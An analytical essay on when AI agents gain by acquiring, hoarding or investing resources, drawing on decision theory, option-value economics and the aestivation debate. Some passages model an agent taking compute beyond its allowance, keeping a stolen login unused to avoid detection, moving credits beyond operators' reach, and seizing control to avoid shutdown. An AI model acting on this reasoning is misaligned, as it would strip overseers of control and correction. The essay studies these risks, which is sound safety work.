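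This condition guarantees that the agent has a use for the energy, and therefore a reason to take it. The model gives the agent no reason to take more than it can use. If the home region already had two 1s and needed only two more, the agent would burn two of its neighbour's cells. Burning the other two would neither help nor harm it, so it could leave them alone and still act optimally. Even a tiny penalty for each cell burned would make leaving them the better choice.

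### What the result assumes

Several features of the model make taking resources easier than it usually is. The agent acts in every region at every step, so working in one never distracts it from another. Its utility depends only on the final state, not on how long the agent takes to reach it, so the milk-delivery problem cannot arise. Unallocated resources need no upkeep. The agent also knows exactly what each action will do.

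The model represents resistance from other people only through its rules for how each region responds. If the other team caught the agent and took back more than the agent had gained, the break-in would not be a cheap lunch and the theorem would not apply. Most of the argument about real agents is therefore about whether cheap lunches are available to them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have reason to take the Earth's resources. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on it holds on the order of 100 million more. They argue that the far greater energy in space would be no reason to leave the Earth and its people alone, unless stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded. This argument is good if the agent can work everywhere at once or has no deadline. An agent with few machines and little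 time would go to the richest source first, and might finish its task before it needed the Earth. The argument also assumes, as Bostrom's does, that nobody can put up serious opposition.

The model is surprisingly uninformative about computing power. It leaves out the most obvious reason for wanting more chips, because its agent has the best strategy without needing any computation to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this. They could represent computing power as a resource that lets the agent act at every step instead of once in a hundred, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning ability might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power.

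Thorstad finds the theorems unsurprising. As a comparison, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also asks why the agent would give the human region a low weight, since its designers choose the weights and could easily set that one high. If they did, the agent would move resources into the human region from elsewhere. He suggests other remedies, such as limiting how much utility the agent can gain, making it averse to risk, or having it ignore plans that people would probably judge catastrophic.

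Giving a region more weight solves only part of the problem in the Bit Universe. An agent that cares about a region burns its cells or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. If the people there wanted some cells to stay at 0, more weight would not help them, because the agent would still value the wrong pattern. The designers would have to describe what people want or make the agent leave certain things alone. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the prediction that designers will fail at this, because the theorems don't address how likely they are to fail.

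### Agents with random desires

Gallow supposes that an ideally rational agent's desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices this makes more likely. He assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Before we learn anything about the agent, we expect every outcome to satisfy it equally well. We also think each outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount, and we treat the agent's desires about different outcomes as independent.

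He also lets the agent care about every detail of an outcome, including how it came about. For example, a proof found using the agent's own computing hours and the same proof found using stolen hours are separate outcomes, which the agent may value differently.

On these assumptions, in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This applies to "take the machines" and "leave the machines" as much as to any other pair. With three or more options, the odds can become uneven, and Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. He measures this, for an action $A$, by

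$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if the agent does $A$. An action with one certain outcome scores 1, and one with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. If desires follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), higher-scoring actions are more likely to be the agent's favourite. They are also more likely to be its least favourite, since an average over several outcomes tends to be less extreme than a single outcome.

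Suppose the proof-searching system can continue its search, stop and report, or break into the other team's machines. The first two options each have one certain outcome, while the break-in has four equally likely ones, depending on whether anyone notices and how they respond. A system with normally distributed desires would choose the break-in about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. The bias is modest, and here it works against taking resources. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. An agent that enhances its own cognition might leave more to chance, because it would not know what it would choose afterwards.

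A bias towards having more choices later is closer to the idea of keeping options open. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes and normally distributed desires, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of wanting the first prize most, so it waits nine times in ten. The result is the same whether it commits to a complete plan at the start or predicts what it will want to do on later days. But waiting gives the agent nothing it didn't already have, and the agent knows which prize it is waiting for.

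The bias towards actions that allow more choices, even if they don't guarantee them, can conflict with self-preservation. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many further plans, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

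The other bias is towards keeping one's present desires, since an agent that changes them may later choose something it would now reject. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. An action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. He notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Having more decisions to make is also not the same as having more power. Removing everyone else might leave an agent with fewer decisions, since other people would no longer force new ones on it.

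Gallow's even odds depend heavily on treating the agent's desires as independent. An agent that wants only a proof would not care whether it had survived one round of roulette or five, so it would take the safe option at once. It would also have no reason to refuse free chip time. Gallow gets different results because he treats how much the agent values one of these near-identical outcomes as unrelated to how much it values another. The Dreamland example exposes the same weakness in the work of Turner and colleagues.

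Gallow includes the details because an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to take a break to seize the resources people live on. But we can count the break as lost time without giving the agent unrelated desires about every detail of how it spends its day. His argument succeeds against the claim that rationality alone makes agents seek resources. To predict what a trained agent would take, we need to know roughly what it wants and how much more of that it would get from another unit of resources.

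### When one more unit is worth its cost

Suppose an agent wants a single proof, and $R$ units of compute give it a success probability of

$$P(R) = 1 - 2^{-R}.$$

Each unit halves the remaining chance of failure, so the $R$th unit adds $2^{-R}$ to the probability of success. This gives diminishing returns, since the first unit adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

Now suppose collecting each unit lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.01, perhaps because it takes time away from the search. The sixth unit adds about 0.016, which more than makes up for the loss, but the seventh adds only about 0.008, so the agent stops at six. If the loss per unit falls to 0.0001, the thirteenth unit still adds about 0.00012 and the fourteenth only 0.00006, so the agent stops at 13. Making the loss a hundred times smaller has roughly doubled the amount of compute the agent takes. The agent has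 a reason to continue without end, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, only if collecting compute doesn't lower its chance of success at all.

An agent that stops acquiring units early may still take more than it is allowed. If the laboratory had allowed only four units, the agent would gain about 0.031 from a fifth and 0.016 from a sixth. At a cost of 0.01 each, it would do better to take both. A rule that raised the expected cost of each unauthorised unit above 0.031 would remove the incentive.

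The downsides of acquiring resources may depend on how capable the agent is. Some people have told Gallow that these downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligence than for humans. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the claim assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about downsides that come from, say, a dislike of stealing. His reply is less convincing about lost time and the risk of failure, which reduce the chance of a proof for any agent that wants one. An agent that works faster or avoids detection more easily loses less time or runs less risk, so it might move from six units to 13 without any change in its goal.

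### Which goals call for large acquisition

A modest goal can still require a lot of compute if the task is hard. Suppose it takes 1,000 units, instead of one, to halve the chance of failure. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, the agent takes nothing, because the first unit raises the chance of success by only about 0.0007. At a cost of 0.0001, it takes almost 2,800 units before it stops, even though its goal is still one proof.

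Other goals have no maximum. An agent might want as many paperclips as possible, with each unit of compute producing the same number. If one unit is worth acquiring, so is the next, and the agent has no reason to stop. Some goals fall between these cases, where more resources always help but each added unit helps less. The natural logarithm of $R$, written $\ln R$, grows this way. It has no upper limit, but each added unit increases it by about $1/R$.

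| Goal | Value of $R$ units | Units taken at a cost of 0.01 each | Units taken at a cost of 0.0001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proof, easy | $1-2^{-R}$ | 6 | 13 |
| One proof, hard | $1-2^{-R/1000}$ | 0 | 2,793 |
| No maximum, shrinking gains | $\ln R$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| No maximum, constant gains | $R$ | No stopping point | No stopping point |

The last row assumes an unlimited supply at a constant price. In practice, an agent that keeps buying chips will push up their price, and one that keeps taking them without permission becomes easier to notice. If each successive unit cost 0.01 more than the one before, starting at 0.01, the agent in the last row would stop at about 100 units because of the rising cost, even though its goal sets no limit.

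Acquiring many resources therefore makes most sense for agents that can keep doing so for a long time before the losses outweigh the gains. This best describes agents whose goals reward an ever-larger total, such as making paperclips, earning money or calculating digits of π. It describes agents with goals they can complete only when the task is very hard or resources are very easy to acquire. A tight deadline makes acquisition less worthwhile for both kinds of goal, because collecting resources leaves less time to use them.

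Developers can change which of these cases applies without intending to. If a laboratory replaces the instruction "prove this conjecture" with "prove as many theorems as you can", there is no longer a point at which the agent has enough compute. If the agent treats the new instruction as its final goal, and each unit of compute yields about as many theorems as the last, it moves from the top of the table to the bottom.

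## When holding resources is worth more than spending them

The models of acquisition don't explain why an agent that has more resources than it can use today would hold on to them instead of spending them. The agent in the Bit Universe, for example, burns a cell only because it has a use for the energy. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out a reason to wait.

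### Irreversible choices

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) compares preserving a piece of land with developing it. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development cannot be undone. The owner does not yet know how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but will find out by next year.

Suppose developed land will yield a benefit of 50 next year whatever happens, while preserved land will yield either 90 or 0, with equal probability. Preserved land yields 45 on average, so an owner who compares only the averages develops now. An owner who waits to learn the value of preservation keeps the land preserved if it is worth 90 and develops it if it is worth 0, which yields 70 on average. Ignoring discounting, developing now makes sense only if it yields more than 20 in extra benefit this year.

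Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general version as

$$\text{option value}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_0(\theta),B_1(\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_0(\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B_1(\theta)]\big\},$$

where $\theta$ is whatever the owner does not yet know, $B_0$ is next year's benefit from preserved land and $B_1$ is the benefit from developed land. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning $\theta$. The second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an owner who chooses separately in each case can always make the same choice in all of them. Fisher concedes that cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had for generations simply used the averages.

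Arrow and Fisher called this amount quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on a dislike of risk. An owner who is indifferent to risk has the same reason to wait. Claude Henry, also in 1974, called the resulting bias against development the "irreversibility effect". *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes quasi-option value as a kind of tax on acting early, equal to the chance that the owner will regret developing multiplied by the size of the loss. In the example, that is half of 40, or 20.

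Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a firm can build a server hall for 800 but could never resell it. The hall would earn 100 in its first year and then either 150 or 50 a year for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 300 after costs, so it passes the usual investment test. But if the firm waits a year, it can build only if earnings turn out to be high, in which case the hall is worth 850 after costs. Waiting is therefore worth about 386 today (half of 850, discounted by a year), which is more than the 300 from building now.

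By waiting, the firm gives up 100 in income. It saves about 73 by paying for the hall later and about 114 by not building in the bad case. The net gain is about 86.

Dixit and Pindyck call this gain the value of an option to postpone, and the environmental economists call theirs the value of information. Fisher shows that the two are mathematically the same. Both values depend on the firm learning something while it can still act on it.

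### Two uses for the same compute

Suppose an agent has a block of compute that it can use once, on either of two projects. One project will yield a value of 100 and the other nothing. The agent considers both equally likely to be the valuable one and will learn which it is next period. Committing now has an expected value of 50. If the agent waits, it is certain to get a value of 100 next period, which is worth 99 today at a discount factor of 0.99, so holding the compute is better by 49.

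If no answer were coming, holding would be worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50 from committing at once. The prospect of an answer raises the value of holding to 99, which gives an option value of 49.5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is 49 here, because an agent that expected no answer would commit and get 50 instead of holding.

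The gap shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. An agent that is already 90 per cent sure which project will pay gets 90 from committing and 99 from holding, a difference of 9. In general, if $p$ is the agent's confidence in its preferred project and $\gamma$ is its discount factor, holding is better when

$$\gamma > p.$$

The agent should therefore commit once it is more than 99 per cent sure if its discount factor is 0.99, or more than 90 per cent sure if it is 0.9.

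Greater ability could make an agent either more or less inclined to hold resources. A system that is better at predicting which project will succeed has less reason to hold them, but a more capable system may also think of more projects. With ten equally likely candidates, committing to one is worth only 10, and holding is worth 89 more.

This reasoning applies only if the agent's choice is irreversible. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reports that uncertainty has no effect on timing when an investor can reverse the investment. An agent can usually stop one program and start another, but it can't recover the hours it has already used. With a fixed budget of 1,000 hours, each hour it spends on the wrong project leaves one fewer for the right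 one. But if it has a machine it can use every day, it might as well start on one project and switch if it learns that another is better.

The answer must also be able to change the agent's decision. Graham-Tomasi proves a version of this for an owner who can develop part of the land and gains less from each additional acre. Expecting information never leads such an owner to develop more in the first year. It leads the owner to develop less if the information might show that the amount they would otherwise have developed was too much. By the same reasoning, an agent that can divide its compute may commit some and hold the rest.

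*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. An agent that has to deliver steady results every day might be this unwilling.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume the information will arrive with time, whatever the owner does. This is often true of prices or a laboratory's plans for next month, but less often of research. A system searching for a proof usually has to try a method to find out whether it works, so leaving a machine idle gives it no new evidence.

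Suppose the agent must spend a tenth of its compute on a trial to identify the right project, and a project's payoff is proportional to the compute that remains. After the trial, the agent earns 90 next period, worth 89.1 today. An agent that considers the projects equally likely to be right should run the trial, since committing immediately is worth only 50. But an agent that is 90 per cent sure which project is right should commit immediately, because doing so is worth 90, slightly more than the trial. Neither agent should wait without running the trial. When information comes from experiments, an agent has reason to spend a little early and keep the rest until it sees the results.

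### Not knowing what one will want

In these examples, the agent knows what it wants but not how to get it. The economist David Kreps studied people who may not know what they will want. His 1979 paper, *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers choices between sets of options, much like restaurant menus, from which a person will later pick one option.

Someone who is certain to order fish gains nothing if the restaurant adds steak to the menu. Someone less certain may prefer a menu with both to a menu with either alone. Kreps shows that, under certain conditions, a person with such preferences acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu $X$ can then take the form

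$$V(X)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in X}u(x,s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible future tastes and $u(x,s)$ is the value of option $x$ under taste $s$, with the likelihood of that taste already included.

Suppose fish is worth 6 under one taste and 2 under the other, while steak is worth 3 and 5. Adding the values under both tastes, a menu with only fish is worth 8, and so is a menu with only steak. A menu with both is worth 11, because the diner can have fish under the first taste and steak under the second. Having computing credits that work for any program, instead of only one, is like having the menu with both dishes instead of a menu with one.

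Kreps later reinterpreted this as a model of unforeseen contingencies, which is close to the idea of an agent holding compute for uses it cannot yet name. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends his analysis and shows how an agent can act as if it had coherent beliefs about a set of possible future preferences. An agent could therefore value general-purpose resources without a list of future projects. But these theorems assume a preference for flexibility and describe its structure, so they do not show that a trained AI system would have one.

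*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation, and that under certain conditions it is equivalent to a lower discount rate. Someone who sees an agent saving resources might therefore be unable to tell whether it is unusually patient or unsure what it will want.

Developers may change an AI system's goal by retraining it, which complicates the case for holding resources. Kreps's diner wants to satisfy whatever taste they turn out to have, but the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe judge the future by their present goals. Suppose such an agent wants proofs today but expects its developers to give it a different goal next week. It has a reason to use its computing hours now, because any it leaves for next week are wasted by its present standard. An expected change of goal can therefore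 favour spending, even though uncertainty about the best way to reach a goal favours a reserve.

### Spending, investing and holding

An agent with spare compute can spend it on its final goal, hold it, or invest it. For example, it might invest by writing a faster search program, training a better version of itself, or doing paid work and buying more chips with the money.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of compute and wants to prove as many theorems as possible. Each unit it spends produces one theorem. Units it invests grow by 10 per cent each period, while units it holds don't grow. With a discount factor of 0.99 per period, spending everything now is worth 100. Investing for ten periods and then spending everything produces about 259 theorems, worth 235 today. Holding for ten periods and then spending everything is worth only 90. Holding comes last because the agent has nothing to learn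 by waiting.

For those ten periods, the investor proves no theorems and its holdings keep growing. Someone who sees only its holdings could easily conclude that it wants resources for their own sake, or that it is saving for something unknown. Its activity would distinguish it, because an investor keeps its machines busy, and its programs or its income should improve. It switches to proving theorems when growth falls to about 1 per cent per period, since slower growth would not make up for the delay. An agent holding compute until it gets an answer should instead start spending when the answer arrives, whatever the growth rate.

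Investing can also be worth more than leaving compute idle when the agent does have something to learn by waiting. In the two-project example, the agent might spend the waiting period improving a program that both projects would use. If this let it do 10 per cent more with the same resources next period, the result would be worth 108.9 today, compared with 99 for leaving the compute idle. A capable agent would therefore often use its reserved compute while it waits.

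Investment is often irreversible too. If the agent spends its compute hours improving a proof-search program and its next task is in chemistry, much of the work may be useless. An agent unsure of its next task has a reason to prefer investments that would help with almost any task, such as earning money, even if a specialised investment has a higher expected return. It should leave compute idle only if every worthwhile investment would tie the compute up for too long or use up hours it expects to need.

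### What to keep a reserve in

An agent can't save unused chip time, so the two-project example works only if the agent can draw on its allowance at any time, as it can with the laboratory's 1,000 hours. If the laboratory instead provides 100 hours a day that expire at midnight, holding today's hours is worth nothing, and even a project with a small chance of success is a better use of them.

The agent could keep chips instead, but companies disagree about how fast chips lose their value. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years. If both companies spread the cost evenly, Amazon writes off 20 per cent of the purchase price of those servers each year, and Meta writes off about 18 per cent. These are accounting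 estimates, and an agent that had to sell its chips quickly might lose much more.

Another reason not to store chips is that a dollar buys more computing over time. If it buys 30 per cent more each year, an agent that keeps $1,000 for a year can then buy as much computing as $1,300 buys today. Money is therefore the better reserve unless there is more than about a 23 per cent chance that a shortage or a ban will stop the agent from buying chips later.

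An agent that owns chips would usually do better to run them or rent them out than to leave them idle, because it can save the income and still have the chips if it needs them. It is therefore unlikely to hold a reserve of unused chips unless it has nothing useful to run, can't rent them out, or expects to be unable to replace them.

Falling prices can also make waiting attractive to an agent that already knows what it wants to compute. If price-performance improves by 30 per cent a year, an agent with a fixed sum of money and no deadline does better to wait another year whenever its annual discount factor is above about 0.77. But the same calculation applies every year, so an agent that kept following it would never compute anything unless progress slowed or something else gave it a reason to stop waiting.

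Contracts are another way to hold a reserve. A contract for reserved capacity guarantees machines at a certain time, but the holder may have to pay even if it doesn't use them. A contract that gives the right, but not the obligation, to buy capacity at a fixed price is closer to what Dixit and Pindyck describe. They compare an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price.

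Access to compute may be the easiest reserve for an agent to maintain. An agent with a working login, or with operators who usually grant its requests, can get compute when it needs it without storing any. This fits the result by Turner and colleagues that a patient agent gains little power from holding something it can always give up and get back. The drawback is that someone else can withdraw the access. Someone looking for stockpiles would miss this reserve, which would be easier to spot by checking whether the agent keeps permissions after finishing the task that required them.

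### Waiting for a colder universe

The most extreme argument for holding resources comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that an advanced civilisation might gather matter and energy and then lie dormant for more than a trillion years, because it could compute far more once the universe had cooled. They call this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals. They were trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is common.

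The argument starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit requires at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

joules, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Today the radiation that fills space has a temperature of about 3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), so the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. As the universe expands, the temperature will fall to about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in roughly 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone would power more computation at that point than burning the whole observable universe would today.

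A computer can avoid most erasures by using reversible operations, which preserve enough information to run backwards. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it would still have to erase bits to create blank memory and correct errors. They also acknowledge that the full gain would be hard to achieve, because a computer warms itself as it runs. Near the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider it more realistic to run at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, where a civilisation could use the supercluster's matter to erase about 10⁹³ bits. It might erase 10⁸⁰ bits if it hurried to finish before protons decay.

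Sandberg and colleagues discuss a "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", the same problem that faces a buyer of ever-cheaper chips. They argue that the waiting eventually ends because the expanding universe has a minimum temperature. Once the surroundings are about that cold, further delay gains nothing and the civilisation should start computing.

Even a tiny discount rate would undermine the plan, because a gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years amounts to growth of only about five parts in 100 billion per year. A civilisation that discounted the future any faster would not wait for the full gain. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would have removed most threats to its survival, so it would have little reason to discount. It might also pause its minds so the wait would seem to take no time. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisation can coordinate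 its members and keep its territory, conditions much like those of Bostrom's singleton.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) weakens the astronomical motive for the idea. It argues that, given how uncertain the relevant science is, humanity may well be alone in the observable universe, so there may be no missing aliens to explain. The paper leaves open whether a civilisation would gain by waiting.

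Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting for the universe to cool would not let a civilisation compute more, at least for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisation must release the entropy, or disorder, from erased bits into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues point out that it could put the entropy into any other system that is below its maximum entropy. They call the gap between a system's current entropy and its maximum "negentropy". One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the surrounding universe.

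For example, the civilisation could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing through the engine would power the erasures, and the entropy from the erased bits would go into the colder object. This could continue until both objects reached the same temperature. The initial difference between them fixes how many bits the civilisation can erase, and in the ideal case that number is the same whether it erases them today or in a trillion years.

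Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that a civilisation could erase information by using up something other than energy. They thought that making an ordered reservoir for this would probably take work, unless the civilisation found one ready-made. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many such reservoirs already exist. Bennett and colleagues have the better argument, because the universe is full of objects at different temperatures and other systems far from equilibrium.

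Waiting can pay once a civilisation has exhausted all the differences within the matter it controls. Suppose everything it has is at one temperature, $T_R$, and only the background, at temperature $T$, is colder. In the model that Bennett and colleagues use, the number of bits it can erase is

$$N=\frac{C\,(r-1-\ln r)}{k\ln 2},$$

where $r$ is $T_R$ divided by $T$, and $C$ is the heat capacity of its matter (the heat needed to warm it by one degree). If its matter is at 100 kelvin and the background is at 50, the expression in brackets is about 0.31. If it waits until the background has fallen to 1 kelvin, the expression is about 94, so it can erase roughly 300 times as many bits. A civilisation that starts at 50 kelvin and exploits each small fall afterwards gains almost nothing from the later falls. The yield from each one is proportional to the square of the drop in temperature, so many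 small drops add up to far less than one large drop.

Even at this stage, the civilisation may not need to wait. With a little insulating matter, it could build a large container to trap some of the background radiation, then run an engine between the container and its warmer matter. This would keep the entropy under its control instead of losing it to space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that, until the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up its negentropy, it would have no reason to delay. They caution that their model simplifies the expansion of the universe, and that a more realistic one might remove the reason to wait even then.

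If the rebuttal is right, the civilisation would have more reason to acquire resources. Controlling more matter would let it trap more radiation, so it would have a reason to take even inert matter with no usable energy. Bennett and colleagues describe the falling temperature as an additional incentive to take over as much of the universe as possible. On their account, the civilisation would expand and compute at the same time.

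## How the risk of loss changes the choice

A civilisation that waits a trillion years for a colder universe has to keep control of its matter throughout. An AI system that saves computing hours for next week has a smaller version of the same problem, because its operators may cut its allowance, shut it down or replace it before then. The agent in the two-project example was certain to keep its compute while it waited. If it could lose that compute, it may do better to commit at once.

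### Break-even loss rates

The loss rate, $q$, is the chance per period that an agent loses its resources. In the two-project example, committing the compute was worth 50 and holding it was worth 99. If the agent might lose the compute before committing it, holding is worth $99(1-q)$, which is more than 50 as long as $q$ is below about 49.5 per cent. An agent with no idea which project is better should therefore hold its compute even if it has almost an even chance of losing it.

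An agent that is already 90 per cent sure has much less to gain from waiting. Committing is worth 90 to it, so holding is better only if $q$ is below about 9.1 per cent. At the other extreme, an agent with ten equally likely projects gets an expected 10 from committing to one, and should hold at any loss rate below about 90 per cent. The earlier condition for holding, $\gamma > p$, becomes

$$\gamma(1-q) > p,$$

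where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $p$ is the agent's confidence in its preferred project.

The risk of loss also makes investing less worthwhile. In the earlier example with growth of 10 per cent per period, spending everything now is better than investing if the loss rate is above about 8.2 per cent. The sleeping civilisation gains so little from each year of waiting that a yearly risk of destruction above roughly one in 20 billion would make the full wait a mistake.

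### Loss and impatience

The formula contains the discount factor and the loss rate only as the product $\gamma(1-q)$. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a loss rate of 5 per cent therefore makes the same choice as an agent with a discount factor of 0.9405 and no risk of loss. The product compounds with each period, so a small risk greatly shortens the longest wait worth accepting. The undecided agent should wait up to 68 periods to learn which project yields a return if there is no risk, but no more than 11 at a loss rate of 5 per cent. For the agent that is 90 per cent sure, the limit falls from ten periods to one.

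*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets out how risk relates to discounting in reinforcement learning. An agent that doesn't discount but has a known, constant chance of $1-\gamma$ per step of its run ending assigns each policy the same value as an agent that faces no risk and discounts by $\gamma$. So if an agent spends its compute quickly, an observer can't tell from this alone whether it is impatient or expects to lose the compute.

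An impatient agent and an agent that fears losing its computing credits behave the same way only if nothing they do affects the risk. Suppose both could move their credits to an account that nobody else can close. The impatient agent would gain nothing from the move, because it would still prefer results today. The agent that fears a loss would have a reason to save, and it may be willing to pay for the move. A risk of loss can therefore give an agent a motive to gain control that impatience does not.

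An agent may also be unsure how large the risk is. Fedus and colleagues draw on a 1998 result by Sozou, who showed that one natural form of this uncertainty gives the agent a chance of

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

of still having its resources after $t$ periods, where $k$ is the average risk it expects at the start. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and have found it in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

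Each period without a loss is evidence that losses are rare, so the agent's expected risk falls over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes this updating and notes that it may change an agent's preference between an early reward and a late one. If $k$ is 0.2, for example, the agent initially expects a one-in-six chance of losing its compute in the next period. After ten periods without a loss, it expects a one-in-16 chance. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its project has a break-even rate of 9.1 per cent, so it should commit at first but hold after those ten periods. An agent might therefore use its compute freely when it is new and start saving it later, with no change in its goal.

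Uncertainty about the risk can also justify a longer wait than a known risk equal to the average. Fedus and colleagues built a test environment called Pathworld, in which the first path takes one step and gives a reward of 1, the second takes four steps for a reward of 2, the third takes nine for a reward of 3, and so on. If the agent knows that the risk per step is 0.05, the nine-step path is best. If 0.05 is the average of many possible risks, the 16-step and 25-step paths tie for best. Long waits usually fail when the risk is high, but they succeed often enough when it is low to raise the average reward.

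### Resources that an agent can lose by using them

Holding a resource can also be safer than using it. An agent with another team's login might keep it indefinitely by never using it, whereas each use creates a record that an administrator could notice. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this choice for governments that know of undisclosed flaws in an opponent's software. It defines a resource's "persistence" as the chance that it survives a year unused, and its "stealth" as the chance that it survives a year in which its owner uses it.

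In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets how much is at stake each year, from 1 to 6. The owner knows this year's roll but not later ones, and has to decide how high a roll justifies using the resource. Axelrod and Iliev set the discount factor at 0.9 and assume that stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 10 per cent, the owner should use the resource whatever the roll, but if it is 100 per cent, the owner should wait for at least a 4.

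Greater stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence fixed at 80 per cent, the owner should wait for at least a 3 if stealth is only 10 per cent. If stealth is also 80 per cent, the owner should use the resource at every roll, because using it adds no risk. There is also no reason to wait if the stakes never change.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The worm relied on four undisclosed software flaws, so it probably had low persistence. Its designers also took great care to hide it, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The model predicts that such a worm would be used promptly, and it apparently was. This is weak support for the model, since they chose the case knowing the outcome and estimated the worm's persistence and stealth from public accounts.

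Under the model, an AI system can have a reason to keep a reserve even if it has nothing left to learn about which project is best. The system may know exactly what the other team's machines would do for it and still not use the login until it has a task important enough to justify the risk of exposure. Until then, its operators would see no unusual activity.

### Seizing control to end the risk

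An agent that values its future use of resources has a reason to lower the loss rate, and the most drastic way is to take control from the people who could shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when this would be worthwhile. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broadly human abilities.)

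The agent in Saklakov's model earns a reward $r$ in each period that it runs. While it obeys, humans shut it down with probability $q$ per period, after which it earns nothing. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds. Seizing control takes up the first period, costs the agent $C$, and lets it earn $r$ in every later period with no further risk. The two choices are worth

$$V_{\text{obey}}=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-q)},\qquad V_{\text{seize}}=-C+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}.$$

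The first formula contains the same product of discount factor and survival chance as the two-project example. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period, obeying is worth about 50.25 periods of reward, and seizing control is worth 99 periods minus the reward the agent loses by seizing it. The agent therefore gains by seizing control if that loss is below 48.75 periods.

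If seizing control costs nothing beyond the lost period, the critical discount factor is

$$\gamma^{*}=\frac{1-\sqrt{q}}{1-q}.$$

At a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, agents with a discount factor above about 0.91 would seize control, and less patient ones would obey. A sufficiently impatient agent would obey even at a very high risk of shutdown. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of shutdown each period gets 1.33 periods of reward from obeying and at most 1 from seizing control, so it would obey.

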